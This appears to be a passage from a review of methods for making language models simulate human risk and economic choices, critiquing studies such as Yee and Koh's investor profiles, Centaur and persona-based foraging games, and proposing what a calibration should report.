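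In the baseline column, the λ of 1.12 and the θ of 0.44 are for GPT-4o-mini alone, while the herding and anchoring figures are averages over four models. Under the same rational profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a λ of 1.90, already within 16% of the human benchmark.

No people took part, so every human figure comes from earlier literature. Yee and Koh set a minimum sample of 100 for these benchmarks and list 300 participants for the λ of 2.25, but Tversky and Kahneman estimated it from 25 students. The main anchoring study had 89 participants, also below that minimum. The human extrapolation figure is a correlation between forecasts and past returns, while θ is a slope. The two match only if forecasts vary as much as returns do. If people's λ is closer to 1.31 or 1.07, as other analyses suggest, the loss-averse profile made the model more than twice as loss-averse as people.

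### Grades and overshooting

Under Yee and Koh's rule, a result must be within 20% of the human benchmark to be graded "strong", but none of the four results they grade as strong meets this threshold. Only probability weighting does, and they grade it as moderate.

A profile that overshoots could still be useful if milder wording produced the human value. For loss aversion, herding and extrapolation, the human benchmark lies between the rational and biased figures. But the tables give only those two points for each bias, so it isn't known whether intermediate wording produces intermediate values. For anchoring, both figures are above the human one, so this argument fails.

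Aiming for the highest value also obscures which model best matches the benchmarks. Yee and Koh describe Claude 3.5 Haiku as the model least responsive to the profiles, yet its biased values of 2.10 for loss aversion, 0.71 for herding and 0.69 for extrapolation were all within 20% of the benchmarks. GPT-4o-mini, which they count among the most responsive, was outside that range on all three.

To check whether the models were reasoning or acting out a stereotype, Yee and Koh wrote ten scenarios per bias in which the stereotyped answer is wrong. In one, an asset priced at $200 has gone bankrupt and has a liquidation value of $5, so any valuation near $200 is a mistake. The models passed 79% to 88% of the loss-aversion scenarios but only 8% to 18% of the anchoring ones. Yee and Koh require a pass rate of 70% for even a moderate grade, but they left the grade for anchoring at strong.

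They also point out that related biases rose together. For example, λ in the gambles had a correlation of 0.42 with the disposition ratio. But this calculation pooled all the profiles, so a loss-averse prompt that raised both measures would produce such a correlation even if the two were unrelated among investors with the same profile.

### The simulated market

To test whether the induced values matter outside the experiments, Yee and Koh put them into a small simulated market in which no language model trades. Half the traders expect the asset's underlying value to stay the same, and the other half expect a fraction θ of its latest change to repeat. They measure momentum, the correlation between returns a few months apart, which was 0.14 for American shares between 1965 and 1989.

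| θ of the trend-following half | Source of θ | Momentum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Assumed rational baseline | 0.02 |
| 0.60 | Human benchmark | 0.12 |
| 0.88 | GPT-4o-mini with the extrapolative profile | 0.18 |

The baseline of zero is an assumption. GPT-4o-mini's measured θ under the rational profile was 0.44. Linear interpolation between the first two rows would give a market of such traders a momentum of about 0.09, so half of the momentum in the last row would appear without the extrapolative profile. The human benchmark also came closer to the real figure than the calibrated model did.

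There is a more basic problem with the published equations, which imply the opposite of momentum. They make the price proportional to

vₜ + (θ/2)(vₜ − vₜ₋₁)

where v is the underlying value. Suppose v rises by 1 and then stays there. At θ = 0.88 the price first rises by 1.44 and then falls back by 0.44, so a gain predicts a loss in the next period. The reported momentum must come from something in the simulation that the equations leave out. Until that is clear, the market adds little support for the calibration.

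### Training on labelled personas

Researchers can also change the model itself. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, trained two small open models, Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, using descriptions of 400 invented people. They first asked the models whether each person was risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse. Llama classed 94.5% of the women as risk-averse, compared with 24.5% of the men. Experiments find that women are more cautious on average, but the difference is much smaller.

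The procedure used these answers as the training labels and used no human choices. For each invented person, the training made the model more likely to produce a statement that matched the label, such as one expressing a liking for risky bets, and less likely to produce one that didn't.

The test used new characters, written to be bold or cautious about gains and about losses. The fitted prospect-theory parameters moved in the intended direction, but not far. For characters who were cautious about both, loss aversion (λ) rose from 0.32 to 0.55 in Llama and from 1.03 to 1.09 in OLMo. Llama's exponent for gains was still 1.21, which indicates risk-seeking, although these characters were meant to be cautious. The training made the characters somewhat more distinct from one another. Nobody compared the parameters with the choices of real people who fit the descriptions, so there is no evidence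 that the training made the characters more human.

### Ten million human choices

Training on real choices can improve predictions much more, as it did for Zhu and colleagues' Qwen model on choices13k. The most ambitious attempt is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They transcribed 160 psychology experiments, covering 60,092 participants and more than 10 million choices, into text. They then left the weights of Llama 3.1 70B unchanged and added 0.15% as many new ones. They trained the new weights to predict only the words that recorded people's responses, not the instructions.

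The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants, then tested it on the rest and on experiments outside the training set. The score is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to each human response, so lower is better. The last column shows scores for models that psychologists designed for the particular task.

| Test | Centaur | Llama 3.1 70B | Specialised model |
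|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task, new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Familiar task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a new domain | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

In the first row, training raised the typical probability that the model assigned to a person's actual choice from 56% to 64%. The middle rows are better evidence of calibration because the gains persisted when the task changed. The last row is harder to interpret. Its questions came from the American law school admission test, which normally offers five answers, and assigning equal probability to all five would score 1.61. If the experiment kept that format, Centaur improved on Llama but did no better than guessing.

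All of these scores measure how well Centaur predicts a person's next choice when the prompt contains everything that person has done so far. Simulating participants requires a model that can produce a whole session from its own earlier choices. Binz and colleagues tested this in three tasks. In one, Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points and people earned 52.8. In another, its simulated participants showed the same mix of learning styles as real ones, including the two extremes.

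*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports less favourable results for Centaur. In a task where the better option changes without warning, Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a specialised model but did not behave similarly when making choices by itself. It also did worse than a specialised model in the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in its training data. In that test, it kept applying old rules and lost track of correct ones much more often than people do.

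Other critics question what the model explains. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mental mechanism and could fit almost any data with statistical regularities, whether or not the data came from people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that judging such a model's performance requires a close look at its training data. A company that only wants to forecast choices does not need a mechanism as long as conditions stay the same. When they change, it has little evidence of whether the forecasts still hold, other than tests like those in the middle rows of the table.

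### Real people's answers in the prompt

A cheaper method is to put one real person's answers in the prompt and ask the model to continue as that person. Lee and Wang (2026) did this with Llama 3.1 70B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8 27B in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* Each model was given a person's word-for-word answers to one psychological questionnaire and then filled in a different one. Each of the 139 questionnaire pairings used 40 people from a panel of 2,058.

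Giving the model a person's answers restored much of the variety that default models lack. On a questionnaire with five possible answers, Lee and Wang measured variety on a scale from 0 bits (everyone gives the same answer) to 2.32 bits (all five answers are equally common). Real people scored 2.20, while Llama scored 1.24 without any person's answers and 2.01 with them. Raising the temperature did not have a similar benefit, and it made the relationships between questionnaires less accurate in all three models.

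The simulated populations also reproduced many of those relationships. In 83% to 87% of questionnaire pairings, the simulated scores were correlated in the same direction as the real ones. Across pairings, the simulated and real correlations agreed at 0.70 to 0.73.

The models were much less accurate about the size of the relationships. In the largest group of pairings, the simulated correlations were off by 0.19 to 0.30 on average, depending on the model. Predicting the average human correlation for every pairing in that group would have given an error of at most 0.15. Some of the models' error is sampling noise from using only 40 people, but Lee and Wang did not test any simpler method, so it isn't clear what the language models add.

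Individual people were even harder to simulate. The correlation between a person's simulated and real scores averaged only 0.15 to 0.21. It rose to 0.42 when Llama was given answers to fourteen questionnaires, though part of the improvement came from questionnaires that measure nearly the same thing.

All of this concerns attitudes and personality, not gambles. A small extension tested whether a simulated person would accept a preselected option. Acceptance rose from 68% to 84% as the prompt included more information, close to the 88% seen in people. But the test used only one respondent's answers, and Lee and Wang call it preliminary.

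### Models that return probabilities

Decision models such as Jev, which did badly on new versions of the Linda problem, return a probability for each option instead of text. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten decision models with eight language models, including GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Haiku 5.5. The researchers did not train any of the models on the human data. They wanted to know whether returning probabilities would by itself bring the spread of answers closer to people's.

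In the first test, the models simulated how 1,000 American households would react to a 10% rise or fall in income. Each question had seven possible answers. The four leading decision models had a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.24 to 0.43 bits from the real answers, compared with 0.66 for an even guess across the seven options. Two of the language models scored about 0.55, and the other language models scored between 1.22 and 2.47. Most language models did worse than the even guess because they put nearly all their answers on a few options.

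The second test used the human data from Mei and colleagues' games. The language models were better at picking the most common human answers, but they were again worse than an even guess at matching the whole distribution, by 8 to 18% of the answer range. The leading decision models were closer to people, but the best beat the even guess by only 2.4% of the range, and Jev did worse than the even guess in both answer formats. In these games, most of the decision models' advantage over language models comes from spreading their answers out, which needs no knowledge of people.

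The third test is the most informative because it varied the conditions. In a 2017 field experiment, applicants for a call-centre job chose between ordinary office hours and an alternative, such as working from home, at different wages. People shifted gradually from one job to the other as the wage gap changed, but the language models switched abruptly, as the Qwen model did when the gamble became worth more than the sure amount. The leading decision models also shifted gradually. The best one's curve was $1.14 an hour from the human curve on average, compared with $1.55 for the best language model.

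About 25% to 30% of the applicants had not paid attention and chose at random, and the researchers removed this effect from the human curve before making the comparison. The share is close to the 28% of random guessers that Thomas and colleagues inferred for choices13k. Nearly all the models showed almost no such inattention, so anyone forecasting what real applicants will do has to add it back.

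A probability returned by a model, like the human shares in choices13k, doesn't show whether people differ from one another or each person's choice varies from one time to the next. That matters in a simulation where the same people choose repeatedly. Some of the models may also have learned from the human data, which were public before the models were trained.

### Personas in a shared risk

A model given a profile can have the intended attitude to risk and still behave unlike people when the situation changes. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a foraging game in which players choose one of nine locations. Location x earns x² points, but a player attacked by a predator loses 10 points. The chance of an attack rises with x, and players have to learn how quickly. They first play alone, then in pairs whose shared location is the midpoint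 of their choices. The researchers compared copies of Llama 3.3 70B with 764 people who had played the same game.

Without a persona, the model's average attitude to risk was fairly close to people's. The fitted risk parameter, where 1 is risk-neutral and lower values are more cautious, averaged 0.65 for the model and 0.74 for people. But copies of the model varied less than people did, with a standard deviation of 0.19 against 0.33. To create more variety, Okada and colleagues wrote eight personas and measured the effect of each.

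| Persona's instruction, shortened | Fitted risk parameter |
|---|---|
| Lean toward the safer option | 0.00 |
| Choose the highest average payoff; weigh gain and loss evenly | 0.33 |
| Weigh risk and safety about equally | 0.70 |
| Lean toward the bolder option | 1.40 |

The wording of the instructions was a poor guide to how the agents behaved. An instruction to maximise the average payoff should produce a value of 1, but it produced so much caution that Okada and colleagues used it as their risk-averse persona. Agents with the really cautious persona chose the safest location in every round. If the researchers had relied on the labels instead of measuring behaviour, they would have built a very different population.

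They used the last three personas in the pairs. The average risk parameter across these 800 agents was 0.96, compared with 0.76 for people. The gap is partly due to the design, since half the agents had the bold persona. With about 28% bold agents and the rest divided equally between the other two personas, the average would have been close to the human average.

Changing the mix of personas would not obviously fix how the agents behave towards their partners. The personas set how much risk an agent took alone but contained nothing about how to deal with another player. People and agents both moved towards the other player's choice, so their averages look similar, but the fitted weight on the partner's preference was 0.21 for agents and 0.34 for people. In human pairs the bolder player moved further on average (0.54 locations, against 0.34 for the cautious player), while in agent pairs the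 cautious player moved further (0.67, against 0.36 for the bolder one). People also adjusted to their partner's latest move, but the agents showed no detectable response to it.

### What a calibration must report

The studies differ in how well they tested their methods, which makes their results hard to rank.

| Method | Problems outside the fit | Whole distribution | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
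| Investor profiles (Yee and Koh) | No | No, averages only | No |
| Training on labelled personas (Liu, Yang and Tam) | New characters, but no human data | No | No |
| Training on human choices (Binz and colleagues) | Yes | In a few simulated tasks | New stories, options and domains |
| Real people's answers (Lee and Wang) | Yes, a different questionnaire | Yes, for one questionnaire | One preliminary test |
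| Decision models (Saxena and colleagues) | Nothing fitted, but public data | Yes | Yes, different wages |
| Risk personas (Okada and colleagues) | Yes, playing in pairs | Average and spread | Yes, alone and then paired |

A calibration should report its error on problems that had no influence on the choice of prompt or training data. Testing it on new people who face the old problems is weaker, because the model only has to repeat the choice shares it has already been given. The report should also compare the error with two baselines. The first is an even guess, which requires no fitting and beat most of the language models in November 2026. The second is a simple regression on the same human data, which shows whether the language model was worth using.

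A matched average can hide two groups with opposite preferences, so the report should give the share of people and of simulated people who chose each answer. It should either include careless answers in the human shares or state how the researchers removed them. If the simulated people will choose more than once, the report should also show how consistent each one's choices are.

Researchers usually run a simulation to learn how choices respond to changed conditions, so they should report separately how far people's choices and the model's each moved when the wage, the stakes, the wording or the partner changed. For example, if a loss-averse profile gives a λ of 2.25 for bets with a $100 loss, researchers should test it on bets with a $10 loss and on decisions about selling shares before anyone uses it to forecast how investors will react to a new fund.

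These figures apply only to the model version and settings that produced them. When Yee and Koh raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1, the variation in their estimates at least doubled. Lee and Wang tested three successive Llama releases on the same 14 pairings, and the newest did worst on every measure. It got the direction of the relationship right in 71% of pairings, compared with 93% for each of the older two.
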